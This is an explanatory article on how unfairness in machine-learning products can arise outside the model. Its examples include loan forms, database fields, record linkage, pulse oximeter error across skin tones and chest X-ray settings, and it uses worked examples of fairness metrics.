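# Unfairness from the non-model parts of machine-learning software: data collection, storage, interfaces and decision rules

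## Which parts of a machine-learning product are not the model, and how can they be unfair?

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Training produces a model, which turns an input such as a loan application into a score, a label or a piece of text. A bank that uses a model to score loan applications also needs web pages to collect them, a database to hold them, code to reshape them, rules that turn scores into decisions, screens for its staff and a log of what happened. Software engineers call these other parts the non-ML components.

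Researchers who study the fairness of machine-learning software look at whether it treats people unequally based on a protected attribute, such as sex, race, age or disability. Most of them examine the model. But a form can exclude some people before any model scores them, and a database that loses some people's records can cause a sound training method to produce a biased model.

### One loan application

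The textbook chapter *Fairness* treats fairness as a concern of the whole system and uses mortgage lending as its running example. Applicants start with a form whose questions and wording someone at the bank chose. The chapter gives the example of autistic customers who find figurative language in a form hard to follow. If the form also had a box for salary but none for casual earnings, people who live on casual work would leave the box blank or give up on the application.

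The database stores the answers and joins them to older records of loans and payments. If the join fails for people who have changed their surname, an applicant with a good history appears to have none. Preparation code then converts the record into the model's numerical inputs, and it must handle the blank salary box. If it writes a zero there, casual workers who left the box blank appear to have no income.

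The model returns a score, say a 72% chance of repayment. A separate threshold rule, usually one line of code or a setting, approves everyone above 80%, refuses everyone below 60% and sends the rest to a loan officer. The officer's screen shows the score and some of the file. Whether the officer can correct a bad score depends on what the screen shows and how much time the bank allows.

The last part is the log, which records each decision and, for approved applicants only, whether they repaid. It therefore doesn't show which refused applicants would have repaid. If the bank retrains its model on the log, past refusals affect later scores. As one way to break this feedback loop, *Fairness* suggests leaving automatic refusals out of the training data and keeping only the refusals that a person reviewed.

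The faults in this walk-through are illustrations, not findings about a real lender. They show where a gap between groups could open.

### Five parts to test

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Testing*, divide machine-learning software into five parts that a tester can examine separately.

| Part | What it is | In the loan product |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past examples with their outcomes | Old applications and repayment records |
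| ML program | Code that specifies the model and how to train it | The bank's training script |
| Framework | A general library that implements the learning algorithms | scikit-learn or TensorFlow |
| Model | The trained predictor | The scorer |
| Non-ML components | The rest of the working product | Form, database, officer's screen, log |

They give two examples of how the last part could cause unfairness: storage practices that leave a demographic group out of the training data, and user interfaces that favour some users over others. They raise both as possibilities and give no measured case of either.

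### When a difference counts as unfair

To call any of this unfair, a tester needs a condition to check. Two common ones compare rates between groups. Write A for the protected attribute, Y for the outcome a person merits, Ŷ for the outcome the software gives, and F for the favourable result. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates, that is, the same share of each group receiving the favourable outcome:

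P(Ŷ = F | A = a) = P(Ŷ = F | A = a′)

Equal opportunity looks only at people who merit the favourable outcome, and requires the software to recognise the same share of them in each group. That share is the true positive rate:

P(Ŷ = F | A = a, Y = F) = P(Ŷ = F | A = a′, Y = F)

Here is an invented lender with 200 applicants.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
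| Approved | 50 | 40 |
| Approved and would repay | 45 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% |

The lender misses statistical parity by ten percentage points but satisfies equal opportunity exactly. It narrowly passes the four-fifths rule from US employment law, under which the lower selection rate should be at least 80% of the higher. An error-free model would do worse on parity, because it would approve 60 men and 40 women. This is why *Fairness* describes the competing criteria as mutually exclusive in most settings, and the choice between them as political.

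If a faulty page in the form makes eight of the 40 women who would repay drop out, the other 32 reach the model. The bank approves 24 of them, which is still 75%, so a tester who counts only the applicants who reach the model finds that equal opportunity holds. Applying the same formula to everyone who tried to apply gives 24 out of 40, or 60%, against 75% for men.

Chen and colleagues define a fairness bug as any imperfection in a software system that makes its actual fairness condition differ from the required one. Whether a product has a fairness bug therefore depends on what its developers required. When the form works, this lender's system has a bug if the bank promised statistical parity, but not if it promised equal opportunity. When the form is broken, the system has a bug under either promise, provided the bank meant the promise to cover everyone who tried to apply.

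### What testers have looked at

For the current version of their survey, Chen and colleagues searched a large database of computer-science publications in March 2023, followed citations, and wrote to the papers' authors for more. They found 100 papers on fairness testing, none of which tested the fairness of a non-ML component or a framework. Most techniques tested the model, and the 41 open-source tools the survey lists cover only data, ML programs and models.

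The survey found no such work partly because of how it defines fairness testing. It counts only work that runs code to reveal fairness bugs in machine-learning software, which excludes manual inspection. A medical study of a sensor that misreads some patients, or a field study of a badly designed form, would not normally qualify. The gap is therefore in software testing, and researchers in other disciplines know more about these faults than readers might infer from the survey's count of zero.

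Later reviews do not close this gap. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) classifies 95 studies, with a search updated in September 2025. It codes 64 as addressing model bias, 34 as addressing data bias and 13 as addressing "user bias", its term for bias that enters through human decisions about requirements, design or user interaction. A study could have more than one code. User bias is the closest category to forms and screens, and only four of those 13 studies also fall under the testing stage of development. All four are also coded for both data bias and model bias, so none is about design decisions alone. Seven of the 95 studies deal with deployment and nine with maintenance, the stages when thresholds, screens and logs are in use. Finding bias is a goal of 75 studies, but explaining where it comes from is a goal of only 21.

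Writing outside the journals has the same emphasis. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025), which covers material such as practitioners' own publications, records 55 passages on fairness in model training and nine on fairness testing and evaluation.

One reason may be that interface faults are already classified as other kinds of defect. *Towards User-Focused Cross-Domain Testing* (de Morais Leça and de Souza Santos, 2025), a review of 12 earlier reviews, found that the literature classifies poor navigation and confusing layout as usability defects and missing support for disabled users as an accessibility defect, while it links fairness defects to data handling. A tester who found the broken page in the loan form would probably report a usability defect, and nobody would compute the true positive rate for women.

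Some evidence suggests that practice is slightly ahead of the literature. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people at a South American software company and found evidence that designers there were testing interfaces for bias. Yet the three targets that emerged from the interviews were diversity among the people represented, consistency of the model and balance in the data. The study covered only one company, and the interviews lasted 15 to 25 minutes, so it is weak evidence about the industry at large. In *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) still described much fairness testing as focused on isolated models and neglecting the systems around them. Their position paper offers no new count, but it agrees with the existing ones.

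### An older account of bias

Researchers had noticed the problem in ordinary software long before. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. A random glitch that denies one applicant a loan is unfair, but it doesn't meet this definition because it isn't systematic. Neither does a clock that runs two minutes slow for everybody, since that error isn't unfair.

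They distinguished three origins of bias. Preexisting bias enters the software from society, an organisation or the designers. Technical bias comes from the limits of the equipment or from how designers solved a technical problem. Emergent bias appears only in use, typically when the users or their circumstances have changed since the design.

Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996), in *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, illustrate the scheme with products that contain no machine learning. Their example of technical bias is computerised punch-card voting, because the physical interface and long written instructions made less-educated voters more likely to invalidate their votes. Their example of emergent bias is American educational games that reward competition, which disadvantage pupils from cultures that prize cooperation. They also report a study by Susan King Roth of a mechanical voting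 machine whose ballot text stood well above eye level for shorter people, many of them elderly women. Roth's finding covers who could read the ballot comfortably, but not how anyone's vote changed.

Friedman and Nissenbaum's leading example is airline booking. In the 1980s, American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo were the dominant reservation systems in the United States. A travel agent typed in a customer's request and got back a ranked list of flights. The ranking rule favoured journeys that stayed with one carrier. A traveller flying from Phoenix to London on American, with a change in New York, had to change planes whichever airline flew the Atlantic leg, but the rule placed American's onward flight above British Airways'. This repeatedly put foreign airlines with few or no flights inside the United States at a disadvantage.

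The screen made this worse because it showed only two to five options at a time, and 90% of the tickets that agents booked came from the first screen. A slightly lower rank could therefore move a flight off that screen. A longer screen would have reduced the effect of the ranking rule, and the small screen would not have given any particular airline an advantage if the rule had been neutral.

The 90% figure measures actual bookings, whereas much of the evidence on software bias stops short of the final outcome. It does not measure the harm, because it cannot separate the effect of appearing on the first screen from the quality of the flights shown there. Good flights tend to rank high and would have sold well from any position. The losers were also companies, not groups defined by a protected attribute.

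All three origins of bias can occur in this one product. If the owners wrote the rule to promote their own flights, the bias was preexisting. The bias caused by the small screen is technical. Friedman and Nissenbaum also imagine a system built only for domestic airlines, where a preference for single-carrier journeys does no systematic harm until foreign airlines join. The bias that then appears is emergent. Their scheme explains how a bias arose, but a tester deciding which part of the product to examine needs a division into components, like the one by Chen and colleagues.

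### Where the model ends

The boundaries between these parts are unclear. Training data is a separate part, but its contents depend on the database and the form. Chen and colleagues count preparation code as part of the ML program, although much of it is routine data handling. They also include decision-making logic in the program. That would cover the loan threshold if it were set in the training script, but arguably not if a manager set it afterwards in the bank's own software.

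A cause of unfairness lies outside the model if changing another part of the product, while keeping the model or its training method the same, changes the gap between the groups. This rule works better than a list of parts.

To check the broken form, the tester repairs the page and keeps the same trained model, and the true positive rate for women rises from 60% back to 75%. Storage faults need the second half of the rule, because the incomplete records have already affected the model during training. The tester restores the missing records, retrains with the same method and compares the two models.

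Data-preparation code passes the same check. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which Biswas and Rajan, and separately Valentim and colleagues, swapped one common data-processing method for another and kept every other setting the same. Some methods introduced fairness bugs and others made the software fairer. The experiments measured the effect on the model's output, but not on decisions about real people. Under the rule, the cause lay outside the model, even though the survey's definition of non-ML components excludes this code.

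Small learned parts seem to be the hardest case. A face detector, which finds the face in a photograph before a recognition model compares it, is itself a trained model. Relative to the recognition model, however, it is another part that a tester can swap. People disagree about whether such a fine distinction is worth making, and the rule does not always give a single answer. For example, if a gap shrinks when the bank repairs its form and shrinks again when it retrains its model, both were causes.

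## How do sensors and reporting channels leave groups out or measure them badly?

A product that scores people needs data about them, which may come from a form, a sensor or a report that somebody sends in. These sources miss some people and record wrong values for others. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) calls the first problem representation bias, which occurs when the data under-represent part of the population and the model then works poorly for that part. It calls the second measurement bias, which occurs when a recorded value is a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure, or a worse proxy for one group than for another.

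They explain the difference with two imagined cases. A medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks, and it misses more of them in women. She suspects that the training data included too few women, so she adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves. A colleague trains a model to pick laboratory technicians from their CVs, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it scores women lower. He also adds data on many more women, but the model still scores women lower because the new ratings have the same prejudice as the old ones.

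A little algebra shows why. Suppose a sensor's reading M for a person in group g is

M = T + b_g + e

where T is the true value, b_g is a constant error for that group and e is random error. Averaging n readings shrinks the random part in proportion to 1/√n, but b_g stays the same size. If a thermometer reads half a degree low for one group, ten thousand readings give a very precise estimate of the wrong temperature. Suresh and Guttag put the point in terms of functions: one function selects people from the population, and others turn their real characteristics and outcomes into recorded ones. Collecting more data changes the selection, but the extra records still pass through the same faulty measurement.

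More data fixes representation bias only if it comes from the people who were missing. It can sometimes help with a bad sensor too, if the recorded outcomes are accurate and the model has some way to tell the groups apart. With enough examples, the model could learn that the same reading means a higher risk in one group than in another. The hiring model could not correct itself this way, because the faulty measurement was the outcome it learned to predict. Suresh and Guttag's hedged claim that more data will "likely be ineffective" against measurement bias seems about right.

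For representation bias, they also cite a case where the effect on a model's output was measured. ImageNet is a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Shankar and colleagues (2017) found that a classifier trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on some categories, such as "bridegroom", when the pictures came from under-sampled countries such as Pakistan or India.

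### Who reports a pothole

A well-known story about people missing from data concerns Street Bump, a smartphone app from the City of Boston. The Boston Globe (2012) reported that the app used a phone's accelerometer to detect the jolt when a car hit a pothole and its GPS receiver to record the location. Its developers then refined it to ignore speed bumps and other false alarms.

Under the City of Boston's *Street Bump Mobile Application Terms of Service*, a driver had to press one button to start recording and another at the end of the trip to upload the data. During the trip, the app stored about 1.25 seconds of accelerometer readings, with the location, whenever a jolt passed a threshold, for example 0.4 times the force of gravity. The app therefore reported a pothole to the city only if someone with a car and a smartphone had installed it, drove over the pothole and pressed both buttons.

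Kate Crawford, then a visiting professor at MIT, argued that the app captured data only from parts of the city where many people had smartphones (Reich, 2013). People still repeat this criticism. It is plausible, but it is inferred from who owns phones. Crawford did not compare the bumps the app recorded with the actual state of the streets, so the usual account doesn't show bias even in the stored data.

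Such a check would have been difficult with the app's own data. According to the terms of service, Street Bump collected only bumps, not routes. A smooth street that fifty drivers used and a broken street that nobody with the app used would both appear to have no bumps. To tell them apart, the city would have needed a separate road survey or a count of trips on each street. The City of Boston's *Street Bump* page says that the city used the data to find and fix problems and to plan longer-term improvements, so neighbourhoods without users could have lost repairs. Crawford's argument does not establish whether any did.

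The evidence on complaint lines is better. Many American cities have a 311 number for problems that are not emergencies. In Kansas City, Missouri, researchers compared 311 complaints with assessments of street condition and a survey of residents. Residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems with their streets, although their need was greater, so the stored complaint data understated that need.

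Imagine two districts with 100 potholes each. Residents report 60% of them in one district and 30% in the other, so the city's database holds 60 and 30. A model trained on this data to predict where potholes will appear would learn that the first district has twice as many. The missing potholes are representation bias. More data from the same channel would not correct it, because the same people keep reporting. Ten times as many complaints would give 600 and 300, which is the same ratio. If the city uses the number of complaints to measure how bad a street is, the unequal reporting also causes measurement bias. Suresh and Guttag say that their categories of bias are not mutually exclusive.

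A city can survey its roads directly instead of relying on complaints. Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard site about city government, describes a survey vehicle from the company Cyvl that drives every street, regardless of who lives there. It detected 3,114 instances of cracked pavement, 715 of weathering and 382 patches that needed evaluation. Residents don't usually recognise some of these defects, so the difference between the vehicle's list and the complaints reflects what residents notice as well as what they fail to report. A city without such a vehicle can estimate under-reporting from duplicate complaints about the same problem.

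### How a pulse oximeter turns light into a number

The pulse oximeter is the best-studied sensor that is less accurate for some people than for others. This small clip, usually worn on a fingertip, estimates oxygen saturation, which is the percentage of haemoglobin in the arteries that is carrying oxygen. Most healthy people have a saturation between 95% and 100%.

The clip shines two kinds of light through the finger, red at a wavelength of 660 nanometres and infrared at 940. Haemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs less of the red light and more of the infrared than haemoglobin without oxygen, so comparing the two gives a clue to the saturation. Skin, bone and veins absorb light too. To isolate the arteries, the device uses the pulse. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger and makes the absorption rise and fall slightly, while everything else absorbs a steady amount.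 For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part. Then it divides the result for red by the result for infrared:

R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

Finally it looks up R in a table. The manufacturer builds this table by testing volunteers whose blood oxygen it also measures directly. A common textbook approximation is

saturation ≈ 110 − 25R

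so an R of 0.6 gives 95% and an R of 0.8 gives 90%.

Dividing by the steady signal should cancel out steady absorption, including absorption by pigment, so the usual explanation can't fully account for the error. That explanation, given in BMJ Group's *Home fingertip oxygen monitors less accurate for people with darker skin tones*, is that pigment absorbs more light and so makes the reading too high. The error must arise because the cancellation is imperfect or because the table suits some people less well. The table may well be at fault, since Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning* that the original validation of oximeters did not use a diverse population. In the textbook formula, a shift of only 0.06 in R moves the reading by 1.5 percentage points.

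### How large the error is

A large British study, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), found errors of about that size in five fingertip models that the National Health Service had given to COVID patients to use at home. The researchers took readings from 903 critically ill adults in 24 English intensive care units, where staff routinely measure oxygen directly from arterial blood, and measured each patient's skin tone with an instrument. Across 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood readings, all five models read higher on darker skin at the same true saturation, by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points on average, according to BMJ Group.

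An error of a point or so matters because patients and doctors act on thresholds. British guidance told patients at home to seek medical help at 94% or lower and to go to an emergency department at 92% or lower. A patient who is truly at 92%, but whose oximeter reads one point high, sees 93% and doesn't go. At both thresholds, the darker a patient's skin, the more often the oximeters missed low oxygen and the less often they raised false alarms. Patients with lighter skin were therefore more likely to get treatment they didn't need. The patients studied were much sicker than typical home users, which limits how far the exact error rates apply to home use.

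Other data sets show how often a reassuring oximeter reading hides low blood oxygen, which doctors call occult or hidden hypoxaemia. In *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026), the oximeter showed 90% or more while arterial oxygen saturation was below 90% in 6.6% of observations for people with light skin, 6.2% for medium skin and 18.9% for dark skin. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* reports a much narrower gap among patients in hospital with COVID-19, with hidden hypoxaemia in 18.3% of Black, 20.9% of Hispanic and 13.0% of White patients. But that study used stricter cut-offs and recorded race, which is only a rough guide to skin tone. The gap also varies across other studies. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* cites some in which hidden hypoxaemia was two or three times as common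 in Black patients as in White patients, and one in which it affected 9.2% of Black infants and 7.7% of White infants.

Not every oximeter reads too high on dark skin. The American College of Cardiology (2025) reported results from the EquiOx study in which readings were too low on average for everybody, but less so for people with dark skin. The difference between groups was still in the usual direction, with higher readings relative to true oxygen levels on dark skin. The difference also depends on the make of device. Of the 34 oximeters in *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, only 11 had a more positive error on dark skin than on light skin. A hospital's data might therefore contain a large bias, a small one or none, depending on which oximeters it bought.

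### What happens when a model uses the reading

Hospitals feed oxygen readings into models that predict which patients will deteriorate or die. To test how oximeter error affects such a model, Martins and colleagues used American intensive care records from 34,252 patients. The records contained 163,396 pairs of oximeter readings and direct blood measurements taken within five minutes of each other. They trained two models with the same method, patients and other inputs, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. One model received the blood measurement and the other the oximeter reading, so any difference between the two had to come from the source of the oxygen value.

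Among patients who died in hospital and whose oximeter had read at least three points too high, the model correctly predicted 63% of deaths when it used the blood measurement and 59% when it used the oximeter reading.

But in the same patients, the oximeter model had the higher overall accuracy. Where the oximeter read too low, both effects reversed. One would expect this if a lower oxygen value makes the model more likely to predict death, so that it catches more real deaths and raises more false alarms. The sensor's error seems mainly to have moved patients across the decision threshold, since the two models often differed only marginally on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold.

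The experiment links measurement error to the model's output for patients with bad readings, but it gives much weaker evidence of a racial gap. Martins and colleagues expected the oximeter model to do worse for Black patients, but the differences were not statistically significant. This is probably partly because hidden hypoxaemia was rare in every group, affecting 3.8% of Black and 2.8% of White patients, so even a large effect on those few people would barely change a group average. Recorded race is again a poor substitute for skin tone. The oximeter model did significantly worse for Asian patients on one task, where its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

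What patients received is a further step. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, asked whether errors in oximetry changed the use of mechanical ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube. They studied decisions by clinicians, with no predictive model in between. A plain comparison of Black and White patients would mix the oximeter's effect with differences in illness. They therefore estimated

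E[Y if Black] − E[Y if Black, with oxygen measurements as if White]

where E means the average and Y is either the chance of ventilation or its length. Everything else about the patient's condition stays as it was, and only the oxygen measurements change.

The effect on who got a ventilator was tiny. Through this path, the rate for Black patients was 0.21 percentage points lower in 37,222 admissions to hospitals across the United States, and 0.46 points lower in 4,897 admissions to one Boston hospital. The effect on duration was larger, with Black patients spending 2.3 hours longer on the ventilator in the national data and 7.4 hours longer in Boston. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clinicians may consider more than oxygen when they decide whether to ventilate.

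These estimates depend on an assumed causal diagram that the data can't confirm. The method changes the true blood oxygen value as well as the device's reading, so some of the effect may reflect real differences in oxygen rather than device error. Neither study traces a bad reading through a model to a patient's treatment.

### What the US regulator asks for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has recognised the problem but has not finished its response. Its current guidance dates from 2013 and, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive, recommends testing an oximeter on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. Accuracy is usually measured by the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error), for which the 2013 limit is 3%.

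A device can meet both conditions and still be inaccurate for people with dark skin. Suppose its readings are off by one percentage point for eight volunteers with light skin and six points too high for two with dark skin, with equally many readings from each volunteer. The root-mean-square error is √((8 × 1 + 2 × 36) ÷ 10), or about 2.8%, which passes. A developer who builds a model on readings from an approved oximeter can't assume that its errors are equal across groups.

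In January 2025 the FDA published a draft replacement, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. MedTech Dive reports that the draft raises the recommended number of participants to at least 150 and divides them into three groups by skin tone, with at least a quarter in each. Testers would assess skin tone both by eye, on a ten-shade scale, and with an objective measurement. The FDA also proposes a prominent label for new devices shown to perform comparably across skin tones.

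The draft is non-binding and marked "not for implementation". In October 2026, the FDA placed the final version among its second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

The right test for pulse oximeters is still disputed. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* applied several standards to the same 34 devices, using groups of 24 participants. Twenty-two devices met the FDA's 2013 limit, but only one met the criteria that the researchers expected the FDA to adopt. Eighteen could pass or fail depending on which participants the testers selected, so the result of a small trial can depend largely on chance. More devices passed with larger groups, so the one-in-34 figure doesn't predict how many would pass a trial with 150 people.

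### Chest X-rays and the settings of the machine

An oximeter measures every group the same way, but its errors differ between groups. Measurement bias can also arise because the method differs between groups. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a company that monitors one factory more closely than another, and so records more mistakes there. Chest X-rays can have a similar problem. Technicians take some images from the side and others from the front or back, and they often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine. If one group has more images of a certain kind, the kind of image becomes a clue to a patient's group.

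*AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models that appeared to detect COVID-19 or pneumonia but had partly learned which hospital an image came from. Models can also recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists can't do. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) looked for an obvious explanation, such as body mass index. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models given the images still scored between 0.92 and 0.99 within groups of similar body mass.

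In *Nature Communications* in 2024, Lotter traced part of this ability to how the images are taken. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites his finding that technical settings, such as the position from which the image was taken, contribute heavily to the recognition of race. Lotter also reported that mitigating these factors reduces bias in underdiagnosis, which is when a model classifies a sick patient as healthy. If so, part of the model's apparent fault comes from how the hospital takes its images. The evidence covers the model's output, but not the care that patients received.

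Researchers disagree about how much of the gap remains unexplained. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that standard models missed disease more often in Black patients. Glocker and colleagues, as summarised by Sutariya and Petersen, found that such differences tend to disappear after controlling for age, sex and the mix of diseases. Both findings can be right, since differences in age and illness between the groups in the data may explain why the model misses disease more often in Black patients, but those patients still go undiagnosed.

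*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a large general-purpose X-ray model on five public data sets and found that it underdiagnosed Black, female and younger patients. The model's gaps between groups were consistently larger than radiologists' gaps. Radiologists also work with images taken in different ways, so hard-to-read images alone are unlikely to explain the extra gap. Differences in how hospitals took the training images could still contribute to it.

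Sutariya and Petersen prepared the images in three ways and retrained the same kind of model each time. Masking blanked out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them, cropping cut the image to a rectangle around the lungs, and a third method evened out the contrast. They then measured how well a small added classifier could predict race from what the diagnostic model had learned. The results below are for images from a hospital system not used in training. The first two columns are AUC scores, and the last is the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups.

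| Preparation | Recognising race | Diagnosing disease | Gap in diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra step | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which made race harder to recognise while barely worsening diagnosis. But the last column suggests that hiding race from a model doesn't guarantee more equal diagnoses. Masking removed the most information about race but did not change the gap in diagnosis, while the contrast method removed none and narrowed the gap slightly. On images from the hospital that supplied the training data, cropping did not make race harder to recognise, and the gap was slightly wider than with no extra step (0.035 against 0.033).

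The experiment builds on Lotter's work but doesn't replicate it. Following his findings, Sutariya and Petersen removed all side views before training any version of their model. They didn't train one with the side views left in, so the experiment can't show how much difference this made.

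## How can storing, joining and cleaning records disadvantage a group?

Even when a form or sensor captures a person correctly, each step between collection and the model can lose more information about one group than about another. A database has to fit each answer into a field of a fixed type. Linking code joins the record to what the organisation already knows about that person, and somebody decides how long to keep it. Before training, developers delete or repair rows with gaps.

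### What a field can hold

A database field has a type, a length and often a list of permitted values, and designers usually choose these for a typical customer. Suppose a bank's customer table requires a first name and a surname of up to 20 letters, and accepts only the 26 letters of the English alphabet. A customer with a single name has to invent a second one. A long double surname gets cut off. "Müller" becomes "Muller" in one branch's system and "Mueller" in another's. They all still have accounts, so the errors go unnoticed until the bank tries to match their records.

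Default values can do similar damage. Some people don't know their exact date of birth, often because their country of birth kept poor records. If the system enters 1 January for all of them, later programs can't distinguish them from people who really were born that day. A program that relies on birth dates to match records will also find many different people with the same date.

Facebook's gender form offered more options than its database kept. In February 2014, the company added a "custom" gender setting with 56 new options, where users had previously had to choose male or female. Rena Bivens, a researcher at Carleton University in Canada, studied ten years of Facebook's programming decisions for her paper *The gender binary will not be deprogrammed*. She found that the change affected only the user interface, according to Carleton University's *Bivens publishes article on coding gender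 on Facebook*. In The Society Pages' *Programming Violence Under a Progressive Surface* (2016), Bivens explained that the software misgendered non-binary users when it stored their new identities, by sorting them back into a binary system in the database.

Commentators disagree about whether such limits are technical. New America's *When Binary Code Won't Accommodate Nonbinary People* partly blames mathematics, because computers need tidy data and people's identities are messy. An article in the New Statesman replies that a database column can hold three values as easily as two. It adds that Facebook let people leave their gender unspecified until 2011, when it made the choice compulsory, presumably to help it target advertising.

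Bivens's evidence supports the second view. Facebook's programmers originally chose to store three values for gender, so the database had room for more than two. She also found that gender became more valuable to Facebook over time, and she argues that mixing binary and non-binary features let the company serve both users and advertisers. In Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms, this looks more like preexisting bias, which came from the company's business, than technical bias.

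Her finding concerns the stored data, not a model's output or what any user received. The loss also makes later testing harder, because a tester must know which users are non-binary to compare their selection rates with those of other users. If the only gender column contains just "male" or "female", a tester can't use it to detect that a model treats non-binary users worse.

Compressing photographs for storage could cause a face-recognition system to make more errors for people with dark skin. The common JPEG format saves space by rounding off fine detail and usually by storing colour more coarsely than brightness. Faint differences in shade are the easiest to lose, and the image of a dark or badly lit face may contain little other detail. A tester can check for this by running the same model on the original and compressed files and comparing how much the error rate rises for each group.

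### Finding the same person in two databases

Many decisions depend on information from another database. Record linkage, also called entity matching, is the process of identifying which entries belong to the same person.

Suppose a lender approves everyone who has a qualifying repayment history, and another company holds the histories. In both group A and group B, 60% of applicants have one. The linkage software finds it for 98% of those people in group A, but for only 90% in group B. The lender therefore approves

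A: 0.60 × 0.98 = 58.8%

B: 0.60 × 0.90 = 54.0%

With 1,000 applicants in each group, the lender wrongly refuses 12 qualified people in A and 60 in B. The same model scores everybody, and it approves every applicant whose qualifying history reaches it. As with the broken loan form, a tester who examines only the records that reach the model finds no fault. The disparity also passes the four-fifths rule, because B's approval rate of 54.0% is about 92% of A's 58.8%.

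The example assumes that the software never attaches the wrong person's history. In practice it can, and the applicant is then credited with a stranger's good record or blamed for a stranger's debts.

Linkage systems usually work in two phases, because comparing every record with every other takes too long. A million records make about 500 billion pairs. In the blocking phase, the software groups records that probably belong together into blocks, for example by the first letters of the surname. In the matching phase, it compares only the pairs within each block. Splitting the million records into 10,000 blocks of 100 leaves about 50 million pairs to compare, roughly one in ten thousand of the original pairs.

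The matcher compares only records that blocking has put in the same block. If the blocks depend on surnames, a woman who changed her name when she married may have records in two blocks, and even a perfect matcher can't join them. Another common method sorts the records by some key and compares only those close together in the list, so it can also miss a match when the two records' keys are far apart.

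Moslemi, Balamurugan and Milani (2024), in *Evaluating Blocking Biases in Entity Matching*, knew of only one earlier study on the fairness of blocking. They propose measuring its main quality, called pair completeness, separately for each group g:

PC_g = true pairs in group g that survive blocking ÷ all true pairs in group g

Blocking can account for the whole gap in the lending example. If blocking keeps every true pair in group A but only 92% in group B, and the matcher finds 98% of the remaining true pairs in both groups, the software links 98% of the true pairs in A and about 90% (0.92 × 0.98) in B. A test of the matcher alone would give 98% for both groups.

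Moslemi and colleagues illustrate the measure with ten invented records, which make 45 possible pairs. Blocking leaves 12 pairs to compare, including all four of the majority's true pairs but only one of the minority's three. All three minority pairs come from one person with three records, and placing one of those records in the wrong block loses two of the pairs. Counting pairs can magnify the effect of one misplaced record, so it seems wise to count the affected people as well.

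They also measure how many needless comparisons blocking removes. In the same example, it removes 76% of the majority's pairs and 71% of the minority's. The matcher then has to reject a larger share of the minority's possible pairs, so it has more chances to declare a false match.

### How matchers treat different names

*Through the Fairness Lens* (Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 complete matching systems on eight data sets. Real linked records about people are mostly private, so the researchers built two of the data sets from public lists. One used the names of computer scientists working in China and Germany. The researchers copied the list, randomly added, removed or replaced a character in the copied names, and tested whether each system could match the copies to the originals.

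The results for six of the systems are below. The first pair of columns gives the true positive rate, and the second pair gives the share of declared matches that were correct.

| System | Found, China | Found, Germany | Correct, China | Correct, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditto | 59% | 85% | 77% | 94% |
| MCAN | 40% | 70% | 86% | 94% |
| GNEM | 78% | 90% | 83% | 92% |
| Random forest | 96% | 89% | 98% | 99% |
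| Logistic regression | 95% | 88% | 93% | 100% |
| Naive Bayes | 99% | 99% | 3% | 58% |

The neural-network systems Ditto, MCAN and GNEM all found far fewer of the true matches for academics in China. Shahbazi and colleagues suggest that Chinese names look more alike when people write them in English letters, so the systems become too sensitive to small differences. A shortage of Chinese examples can't be the reason, because the researchers included more than six Chinese pairs for every German one.

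The random forest and logistic regression, which are older and simpler methods, found slightly more of the Chinese matches than the German ones. Naive Bayes found 99% of both, but it declared matches far too freely, and 97% of its declared Chinese matches were wrong. It would still look perfectly fair to a tester who checked only the true positive rate.

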